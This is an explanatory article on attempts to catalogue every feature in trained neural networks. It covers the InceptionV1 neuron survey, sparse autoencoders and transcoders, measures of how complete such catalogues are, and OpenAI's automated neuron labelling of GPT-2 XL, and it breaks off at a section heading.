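# Attempts to catalogue every feature in trained neural networks

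## What it takes to catalogue a trained network

A catalogue of a trained neural network lists its parts and describes what each one responds to or does. Nobody designs these parts by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network classifies images or predicts text well, and it leaves no record of what any weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reconstruct how a trained network computes its outputs, has mostly studied single units or the few units behind one behaviour. A few research teams have tried to cover whole regions. They have gone through every unit in the early layers of an image classifier, every attention head of a small language model, and lists of millions of features learned from commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

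How close any of these attempts came to a complete list depends on what counts as a part of the network and what counts as explaining one.

### The parts

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the resulting vector is a neuron. A neuron has a single value, called its activation, at each position of the input. A position is a patch of an image or a token (a word or part of a word) of a text. A neuron "fires" where its activation is clearly above zero.

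Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also keep a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It starts as a code for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from the stream at one token into the stream at another. An MLP layer works on each position separately and contains the neurons.

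The residual stream has no neurons. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so no coordinate of the stream is a more natural unit than any other direction. In an MLP layer, the non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes those coordinates from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word "neuron" for such coordinates. Anyone cataloguing the residual stream therefore has to find the units before describing them.

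### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The obvious way to catalogue a network is to list its neurons and what each responds to, and this works well for some neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular angle, and another that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. It also describes neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When researchers optimised an image to excite this neuron as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common shape that would explain all three responses.

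A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. A longer description can cover them, up to a point, but the neuron's connections are harder to describe. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them one at a time.

InceptionV1 also provides some evidence about the cause. A neuron in one of its middle layers detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of the image region it covers and car windows at the top. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron, and the car signal is spread across a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this arrangement superposition and think it saves neurons, since later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. A feature is a direction in the network's activations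 that represents one property of the input. The general superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

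In the pentagon, switching on one feature at strength 1 produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the two directions further round. A ReLU removes the negative readings and a small threshold removes the 0.31. If two features are on at once, though, the stray readings add up and the ReLU and threshold can fail to remove them, so the arrangement needs features that are seldom active. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the arrangement as having far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible patterns of active features. When features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons have to be polysemantic.

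Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and still found neurons they could not interpret cleanly. They explain this with a toy calculation. A network has one on/off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each followed by its own token. Its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. If the neuron fires only in context A, the network can give the correct token a probability of 1 there, but must split its probability among three tokens in the other contexts, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln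 2, or about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. Bricken and colleagues concluded that they could not get clean neurons by changing how language models are built, and looked for features inside ordinary models instead.

### The sparse autoencoder

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds activations from a few active features at a time. It takes a vector x of activations from one place in the network under study. An encoder first computes how active each feature is:

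f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature, and the product measures how far x points along each row. The bias b_enc sets a threshold, and the ReLU turns everything below the threshold into exactly zero. A decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of feature directions d_i, plus a constant vector:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i(x) d_i

The dictionary usually has many more features than x has dimensions, up to 256 times as many in the experiments of Bricken and colleagues, so there are endless ways to write the same x. Training chooses among them by minimising this loss over a very large sample of activations:

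L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with total feature activity and so pushes most features to zero on any given input. The coefficient λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accurate reconstruction. Penalizing the *number* of active features would be ideal, but that number changes in whole steps, which leaves the training procedure no slope to follow.

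An autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction by shrinking every f_i and lengthening every d_i to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who built the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, which has much the same effect.

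A perfect reconstruction does not minimise the autoencoder's loss. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the simplest case, in which a single feature has a correct activation of 1 and the sparsity penalty's weight, λ, is also 1. If the autoencoder outputs an activation of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = ½. Training therefore favours half the true value, even though the autoencoder could output all of it. Their gated design avoids this bias by calculating separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

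A training run produces a dictionary, which is the full set of features found for one place in the network. In practice, "feature" has come to mean an entry in such a dictionary. The loss does not measure whether an entry means anything to a person. Researchers have found empirically that sparse directions tend to coincide with properties a person can recognise, but this can fail for any given entry. The number of entries is also partly the researcher's choice, since a larger dictionary often breaks one feature into several narrower ones (feature splitting).

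A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained to reconstruct its own input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) instead trains transcoders to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. A transcoder therefore imitates the layer's computation, while an SAE describes the activations at one place in the network.

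Dictionary entries that never activate on a large sample of data are called dead features. The sample size is a matter of convention. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million examples, and Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens. By the second standard, about 65% of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has 34 million entries, was dead. Counting only dead features can overstate how much of a dictionary is in regular use. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), more than 99% of the features in one standard type of dictionary fired at least once in a million tokens, but about three quarters fired so rarely that they counted as "near-dead".

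It is still unclear how much dictionaries add to a network's own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 publicly available transcoders for features whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron. The transcoders were built for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models. Such features were a minority of each dictionary, but in late layers they accounted for roughly half of all feature activity, and in some models well over half. Neurons also looked about as clean as transcoder features when the comparison used only their strongest activations, but noticeably worse over the full range of activation.

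The transcoders did much better on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best-matching feature and the best-matching neuron, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The feature was responding to the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron almost never was. So a dictionary captures concepts that no list of neurons contains, though in late layers a good part of its activity comes from features that duplicate individual neurons.

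### Four measures of completeness

Nobody can compute what share of a network's features a catalogue has found, because nobody knows the total, so researchers have had to report other quantities. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) says the number of features that models actually use "remains poorly understood". Even the definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admit is slightly circular.

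*Share examined* is the fraction of units in the chosen part of the network that a person or a machine looked at. *Share explained* is the fraction of units whose description passed a stated test. The two can differ widely. Dunefsky and colleagues drew 50 random features from a transcoder for Pythia-410M, a small open language model, and mixed in features from an SAE. They looked for a pattern in the texts that activated each feature most strongly, without knowing which of the two it came from. They judged 41 of the 50 transcoder features interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 not. That is 82% explained, but the sample covers only a tiny part of the dictionary. To cover a whole dictionary, researchers use automated interpretation, in which a language model writes each description and the test is how well a language model can predict the feature's activations from it.

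The share of features explained means little unless the test for an explanation is also reported. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at the examples that activate them most, so they sampled from the whole range of activation. The share also depends on whether dead features are counted. If a dictionary has 1,000 features, 650 of them dead, and 280 descriptions pass the test, the share explained is 80% of the live features, or 28% of the dictionary.

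*Concept coverage* starts with a list of concepts that the model demonstrably knows, such as chemical elements or the boroughs of London, and measures the fraction for which the dictionary has a specific feature.

*Behaviour recovered* needs no descriptions at all. It is the share of the network's performance that survives when the dictionary's reconstruction takes the place of the real activations. The usual formula, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues state under the name "loss recovered", uses three measurements of the network's loss on the same text:

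behaviour recovered = 1 − (L_dictionary − L_intact) / (L_baseline − L_intact)

L_intact is the loss of the untouched network, L_baseline is its loss with the activations set to zero, and L_dictionary is its loss with the activations replaced by the reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is all zeros scores 0%.

In an invented example, the intact model has a loss of 3.00. Setting one layer's output to zero raises the loss to 3.50, an increase of 0.50. Substituting the dictionary instead raises it to 3.105, an increase of 0.105. The dictionary therefore recovers 1 − 0.105/0.50 = 79% of the layer's contribution.

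The cost of 0.105 is a fact about the dictionary and the model. The 0.50 depends on what the tester chose to count as nothing. One could replace the layer's output with its average over many texts, which is gentler than zero because it keeps whatever the layer contributes everywhere. Or the dictionary might describe the residual stream, in which case the tester zeroes the stream itself, as in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). That wipes out everything the earlier layers computed, along with the identity of the token, and the loss shoots up. With the same damage of 0.105 and invented baselines throughout:

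| What scores 0% | Loss at that baseline | Behaviour recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's average output | 3.30 | 65% |
| The layer's output set to zero | 3.50 | 79% |
| The whole residual stream set to zero | 10.00 | 98.5% |

The score also depends on how important the layer is. In a deep network, the other layers may largely make up for a missing one. If zeroing the layer raised the loss by only 0.05, a dictionary that raised it by 0.105 would score −110%, worse than deleting the layer. Percentages from different places in a network, or from different networks, are therefore hard to compare without the raw losses.

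### How the measures come apart

A catalogue can score perfectly on one measure and still be incomplete. If a layer's own neurons are used as its dictionary, the reconstruction is exact and 100% of behaviour is recovered, but no neuron has been explained. A dictionary of only ten features, all of which pass their test, is 100% explained but leaves out almost all of the layer's function. Examining every unit is not enough either, since a person can study a unit for an hour and still not know what it does.

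These are extreme cases, but milder versions occur in real dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed at its random starting values during training, or close to them in one variant. The ordinary SAEs reproduced more of the variation in the activations in all 30 comparisons. Their advantage was statistically significant in only 21 of the 30 on a test of whether single features pick out known concepts, and in 20 on a test of editing the model's behaviour through its features. A respectable score is therefore weak evidence that training found the features the network uses.

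A smaller reconstruction error does not always mean that a model's behaviour is better preserved. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of an MLP layer and trained a single matrix to correct the output. The resulting model had a much larger reconstruction error than one using transcoders, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what the transcoders reconstructed evidently had little effect on the model's predictions.

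Behaviour recovered is also an average over tokens, so rare concepts barely affect it. If a concept comes up once in a million tokens, and losing its feature raises the loss by 5 units each time (a gross error), the average loss rises by only 0.000005. In the worked example, where the layer was worth 0.50, that lowers the score by a thousandth of a percentage point. A dictionary could lack thousands of such concepts and still score above 90%. Bricken and colleagues expect such a long tail, with more and more features needed for each further gain in the score.

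Checking concept coverage can detect those gaps, but only for concepts on the list being checked. A dictionary with a feature for every chemical element might have none for grammar. A detected gap is also ambiguous. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all. They point out that the reconstruction may still carry the missing information through a combination of broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City.

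## InceptionV1: every neuron in the first five layers

Researchers at Google built InceptionV1 in 2014. An ensemble of such networks, called GoogLeNet, won that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The network has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a small group to go through one by one. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, set out to think at least briefly about every one. In 2020 he and five colleagues published a survey that sorts the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families.

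InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that a neuron applies the same weights at every point of a grid over the image. Each neuron in the first layer has 112 × 112 activations per image, and one that detects a vertical edge can detect it anywhere in the picture. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the paper that introduced the network, gives the size of each layer, and the first five add up to the survey's total:

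| Layer | Neurons | Some of the families in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabors, colour contrast |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, high-low frequency, black and white, small circles |
| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries, curves, spirals, fur, early heads |

This total depends on a convention about which units to count. Inside mixed3a and mixed3b, some of the input passes through narrow layers, which have 112 units in mixed3a and 160 in mixed3b. These units have their own ReLUs, but Olah's team treated each narrow layer and the one after it as a single step and did not list the narrow layer's units. Counting them would add 272 neurons, increasing the total by about a quarter.

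The team began with the early layers because a neuron there is only a few steps from the pixels. Later layers already seemed harder to understand. An appendix to *Feature Visualization* (2017) had shown a picture for every unit in nine layers, from mixed3a almost to the output. Some neurons were polysemantic by the sixth of these layers, and the pictures in the ninth were mostly collages that made no sense.

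### The evidence for a label

A feature visualization is an image made to activate one neuron as strongly as possible. The researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Every visible pattern in the result is there because it raised the activation, so the image shows what causes the neuron to fire. But it shows only what activates the neuron most strongly, and *Feature Visualization* recommends also looking at real images, which can show what activates it weakly or moderately.

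These real images, called dataset examples, come from the network's training set. They show how the neuron responds to the photographs it normally receives, but they can't distinguish what makes it fire from what merely appears alongside. If a neuron fires for pictures of dogs, it might be detecting the head, the snout or a texture found only on heads. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) used such a neuron to show how dataset examples and feature visualizations work together. The neuron's feature visualization contained a snout, eyes and fur in the right arrangement, which made "dog head" the better description.

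The team also looked at the weights coming in from the previous layer, which show how the network builds the neuron, and the weights going out to the next, which show how the network uses it. Two neurons in neighbouring layers often have a small grid of weights between them, such as 3 × 3, with one weight for each relative position. When the first neuron fires at a given position, a positive weight there excites the second neuron and a negative weight inhibits it. The team ranked the connections by the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each grid. Readers could open any neuron in the survey and see its 50 strongest connections on either side, so they could check whether the team had picked flattering examples.

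A weight can be interpreted only once the neurons at both ends have labels. In the first layer, the inputs need no labelling because they are the red, green and blue values of pixels. From the second layer on, each interpretation depends on the labels in earlier layers, so a mistake in conv2d1 can mislead someone reading the weights into conv2d2.

### From edges to boundaries

Most neurons in conv2d0 are Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at one angle, or colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one colour beside another. According to *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, these two groups make up 85% of the layer. Both types are messier than in more recent networks. Olah's team guessed that the training signal had barely reached the first layer, because InceptionV1 predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

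Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights. Suppose s measures how well a patch of the image matches a filter, with a negative value when light and dark are the wrong way round. Biases aside, the filter outputs ReLU(s) and its opposite outputs ReLU(−s), so each is silent where the other fires. A "complex Gabor" in conv2d1 has positive weights from both. If these weights are equal, its input is proportional to

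ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|

and it responds to the edge whichever side is dark. It also adds up Gabor filters with similar orientations, which makes it less sensitive to the exact position of the edge. Olah's team called this pattern a union over cases and found it in later layers too.

Simple shapes appear in conv2d2. About a quarter of its neurons respond more strongly to a single long line than to a patch of stripes. Others respond to tiny curves, corners or textures, and one responds to a very small circle. In the feature visualizations, the curves are visibly made of short Gabor segments.

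One of the simplest circuits in mixed3a detects the absence of colour. Almost all the large weights into this black-and-white detector are negative and come from colour detectors. Since those detectors never output less than zero, something else has to push the neuron above zero when they are silent, such as a positive bias b. Its activation is then roughly

ReLU(b − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − …)

where each c is the activation of a colour detector and each w is the size of its negative weight. With invented values of b = 1 and w = 2 throughout, a grey patch leaves every c at zero and the neuron outputs 1. If a patch of red brings one colour detector to 0.8, the sum falls to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the ReLU outputs zero. Any single colour is enough to silence the neuron, so it computes NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). Such a neuron can help the network recognise greyscale photographs, which may be more common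 in some ImageNet classes than in others.

The team sometimes reinterpreted a neuron after examining its outgoing weights. Some units in mixed3a look like triangle detectors, and the network builds them from lines at suitable angles. But the next layer seems mostly to use them to detect several edges at once, or to combine them with many other units to detect convex boundaries.

The survey also found a family of neurons that nobody had thought to look for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines fifteen neurons in mixed3a that fire where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one, such as a sharp microphone grille against a blurred background. They also fire where the texture changes within one object, so they are not simply boundary detectors. When the researchers drew artificial patterns with fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, each neuron responded to a limited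 range of orientations, and together they covered the full circle.

All fifteen neurons have incoming weights from the same two groups of neurons in conv2d2, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse ones. On one side, a detector has positive weights from the fine group and negative weights from the coarse group, and on the other side the signs are reversed. Detectors for different orientations have different arrangements of these weights. The researchers found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, three other image classifiers, each between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. This is some evidence that the family is not just an accident of one training run.

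In mixed3b the network combines these signals to detect object boundaries. Neuron 345, for example, detects vertical boundaries using input from detectors for edges, colour contrasts, line endings and high-low frequency changes. It responds to a change in texture in either direction, since either can mark a boundary. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b most strongly connected to the high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries.

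### How much the labels establish

Olah's team investigated many of the 1,056 neurons for only a few minutes each, though some later got whole articles. The team suspected that some of its families were real groupings, but described many others as categories of convenience or ones it had little confidence in. The hardest cases were in mixed3b, where many units are too complicated to describe in terms of edges and shapes but not specific to any object. Some seem to be partial detectors of an animal's body part, but they also respond to many other things.

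In a talk the same year, Olah said that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of about 80% in early vision. If early vision means the five surveyed layers, the team had explained roughly 845 neurons there and left 210 unexplained. The researchers examined every neuron in those layers, but the 80% is their own judgement, and Olah gave no test in the talk for deciding whether a neuron was understood.

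Bau, Zhou and colleagues had already published an automatic method with an explicit test in *Network Dissection* (2017). It compared individual units with a fixed list of objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. The images came from a collection called Broden, in which most examples have labels for individual pixels (*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, 2017). The method compares the area where a unit fires strongly with the area that people marked as, say, grass. The score is the intersection of the two areas divided by their union (IoU), and the unit gets the label of the highest-scoring concept.

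A unit counts as a detector if it scores at least 0.04. If the two areas are the same size, an overlap of just under 8% of each is enough. *110/384 units covering 40 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a results page from the project, lists the labels for one layer of another network. Even at this threshold, only 29% of the units passed, and seven of those were grass detectors, with scores from 0.04 to 0.12.

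Olah's team compared its labels for mixed3b with those from Network Dissection. Many units that looked like detectors of curves, boundaries or eyes had weak matches to something else, often an object that such an early layer was unlikely to recognise. For example, Network Dissection matched neuron 372 most closely with cats, but the neuron appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. An automatic method can only assign labels from its list, and a list of nameable things is a poor fit for a layer whose units respond to fragments of shape. The human labels look better here, but nobody had tested them in a way that could have shown they were wrong.

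### Ten curve detectors in depth

Nick Cammarata, Olah and colleagues ran such tests on the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They split the statement that a neuron detects curves into several claims. Curves themselves had to cause the neuron to fire, not something that tends to appear with them. The neuron had to respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and have no unrelated second meaning. Together, the ten neurons had to cover every orientation.

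Feature visualization supported the first claim. It produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded differences between the generated images. For real photographs, they concentrated on neuron 379. To find which parts of an image excited it, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight into the neuron, and found that the curves were responsible. Many of the images that excited the neuron most were of clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector.

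Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The groups were curves, imperfect curves, curves facing a clearly different way, and unrelated images. The sample included a fixed number of images from each band of activation, so that the rare strong responses would be represented. The groups separated well by activation, and the images that activated the neuron most strongly were curves.

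The weak activations were harder to interpret. Neuron 379 fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Most of the images labelled as curves activated it barely or not at all, because such cases are so much more common and perhaps also because some images were mislabelled. The researchers therefore did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects. Instead, they weighted each activation by its size as well as its frequency, so that an activation of 500 in one case out of 1,000 counts as much as an activation of 5 in one case out of ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

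The remaining 45% came from images that Cammarata had put in the other groups. The researchers traced the activations back and concluded that many of these images contain faint curves he had missed. This is plausible, but the tracing relies on the network's own earlier curve detectors, so it is not an independent check on the label.

Artificial images avoid the problem because the person who draws them knows exactly what they contain. The researchers drew curves of every orientation and a range of sizes, and some of them raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. As a control, they drew angles, which also contain lines pointing in the right directions. The angles produced weaker responses, and gradually rounding them made the neurons fire more strongly. Changes to a curve that were too small for a person to notice could also shift the activation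 by several standard deviations.

The most demanding test was to build the detectors from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using what they had learned about how edges become lines and lines become curves. Its curve neurons responded much like the originals to artificial curves of different sizes and orientations. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work in the Alignment Newsletter, noted that the network had about 50,000 parameters and that its author set them without looking at the original weights. This was possible because many of the neurons are rotated copies of one another, which Shah estimated cuts the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. He also noted that the copy handled colours and textures less well than the original, so the hand-written algorithm captured the shape detection but not everything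 else the learned weights do.

Ten neurons are about 1% of the survey, and the researchers had chosen them partly because curves are easy to draw and only slightly more complex than Gabor filters. We can infer little from their success about the confusing units in mixed3b. Cammarata's team argued that a quick look is usually enough to find a neuron's main function, as it had been for curves. But the survey's labels also depend on neurons having no second function, and a quick look is much weaker evidence of that.

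The study also found that the family's ten neurons leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. Some other neurons, which the researchers called double curve detectors, respond to curves at two quite different orientations and help fill the gaps.

### The same layers with sparse autoencoders

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, re-examined these five layers with sparse autoencoders. If the network stores features in superposition, examining one neuron at a time would miss some of them. The gaps among the curve detectors were an obvious place to look for such features.

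Gorton trained the autoencoders on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image, 5 billion activations in total including repeats. Most positions in a photograph produce little activity, so Gorton sampled more heavily from those with large activations. The network splits into parallel branches in mixed3a and mixed3b, and Gorton used only one branch of each. Based on the layer sizes in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, the autoencoders cover 544 of the survey's 1,056 neurons. The mixed3b branch was a natural choice because all 30 of the layer's curve-related features are in it, according to a later summary in Dynamically Typed.

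The dictionaries contained curve features that closely matched the known neurons, and others that responded to orientations no neuron had responded to. Gorton used the same artificial curves as Cammarata's team, so the results are directly comparable. A complete inspection of the network's neurons had missed its representations of these additional orientations.

The dictionary also helped explain neurons that the survey had left unexplained or described too simply. Olah's team could not categorise neuron 44 of conv2d1. In the dictionary it contributes to various features, including brightness gradients in several directions, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. Neuron 376 of mixed3b, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists as an object boundary detector, split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur, both at the same orientation. The original label combined these two features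 but was not wrong.

One of the double curve detectors split less cleanly. Its three main features were a single curve at each of the two orientations and another double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature grew weaker and the two single curve features grew stronger. The trend fits the suspicion, but it comes from three settings on one neuron. Whether "double curve" belongs in the catalogue therefore depends partly on the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses.

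Like Bricken and colleagues, Gorton sampled images from the whole range of activation, divided into ten equal bands. The paper is still a collection of examples, and Gorton calls it a "very early report" that makes no systematic case. It does not report what share of the features were interpretable or how much of the network's behaviour they recovered. It shows that the list of neurons was missing features, but not how many.

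### Catalogues of newer vision models

Dictionaries have since become a standard tool for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Some studies train dictionaries for purposes other than listing everything a model represents. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) mainly tests whether the features are useful, for example for steering image generation. *IRIS* (2026) counts only orientation-selective features, so it is loosely related to the survey's work on Gabor filters. It fits a dictionary of 2,048 features to every block of every model, with identical settings, so that the share of orientation-selective features can be compared across models. It trains each dictionary on only 256 photographs, so rare features could easily be missing.

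The closest successor to the InceptionV1 survey is *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. Fel and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 32,000 features, which they call concepts, on the model's output for 1.4 million images. The autoencoder describes each image patch's vector of 768 numbers with about eight active features, and its reconstruction reproduces over 88% of the variation in the activations. Fel and colleagues also required every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations, to stop the dictionary from changing too much between training runs.

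Fel and colleagues organised their catalogue of 32,000 entries by use. DINOv2 supports tasks such as classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth, each through a simple linear readout. The researchers measured a feature's importance for a task by multiplying its average activation by how strongly its direction feeds the readout. The 50 most important features for outlining objects all follow contours. The depth features fall into three main families, which respond to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. The texture family resembles InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors. Fel and colleagues call this taxonomy "not exhaustive" because some depth features combine several cues.

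Classification relied on a stranger kind of feature, which Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept. For a picture of a rabbit, one of the most important features fires across the image except on the rabbit, and stops firing when the researchers mask the rabbit. Someone who saw only where it fires would probably label it as background. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) argues more generally that people can interpret a feature from the images or patches that activate it most if the feature is tied to one place, but that this can fail for other features. Such mislabelling was less of a risk in the early layers of InceptionV1, because a neuron there only receives input from a small area around its position.

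The DINOv2 study also casts doubt on cataloguing features as a list of directions. Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few nearly independent directions. In this dictionary, groups of directions were more closely aligned than random directions would be. Some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions and represented opposites, such as white and black shirts, so two entries described the ends of one scale. Three features, which encode position in the image, fired across the whole dataset. Fel and colleagues propose that a patch's activation may instead be a sum of blends between typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. A concept would then be a bounded region around such examples, which a list of directions could only approximate.

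## GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B: a machine-written label for every neuron

Olah's team could spend a few minutes on each of InceptionV1's early neurons, but language models have too many neurons for that. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 MLP layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 neurons. Labelling them at three minutes each would take one person more than seven working years. In May 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI) described how GPT-4, a much larger model, wrote a short description of every neuron.

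They also automated the checking by having a machine score every description, because there were too many for people to read more than a sample.

### Explain, simulate, score

The researchers first find the text excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly. They convert its activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is the neuron's highest observed activation and negative values become 0. They then give GPT-4 a few solved examples from other neurons, followed by the excerpts as a list of tokens with a number beside each. *大语言模型的解释*, a set of Chinese notes that quotes the paper at length, reproduces one of these examples, in which "together" has a 3, "ness" a 7 and "town" a 1, and the description is "phrases related to community".

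In the second step, GPT-4 simulates the neuron. It receives the description and an excerpt, but not the activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The simulated activation is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gives each one. For example, if it gives 8 and 10 a 50% probability each, the result is 9.

The third step compares the simulated activations with the true ones. The score is the correlation between them, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose GPT-4 has labelled a neuron "days of the week" when it really fires only on "Friday". With invented activations:

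| Token | The | shop | opens | Friday | and | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The true activations average 1 and the simulated ones average 3. Multiplying the two deviations from average at each token and adding up the results gives 3 + 3 + 3 + 30 + 3 − 6 = 36. The squared deviations add up to 30 for the true activations and 108 for the simulated ones, so

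score = 36 / √(30 × 108) ≈ 0.63

Predicting 9 instead of 6 on "Friday" does not by itself lower the score, because correlation ignores scale. The false alarm on "Sunday" lowers it. If the sentence had ended in "closes" and GPT-4 had predicted 0 there, the score would have been a perfect 1, even though the label would still have been wrong.

A real score pools the tokens of ten excerpts. Five are among those that activate the neuron most and five are random, according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). Random text alone would be a poor test because most neurons fire rarely, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*. With the mixture, a polysemantic neuron may also score decently, since a short description may cover its strongest responses even if it misses the rest.

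Bills and colleagues checked the correlation score against a more expensive one, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL is running:

ablation score = 1 − D_simulated / D_average

D_simulated is the resulting change in the model's next-token predictions, and D_average is the change when the neuron is held at its average activation. The formula has the same form as behaviour recovered, applied to one neuron. The two kinds of score tended to rise together, but according to the notes that quote the paper, descriptions with a correlation of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only 0.6 on the mixed excerpts and 0.3 on random text. A description can therefore match a neuron's activations closely and still miss much of its effect on the model. The team used correlation for most of its results because it took much less computation.

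### The scores

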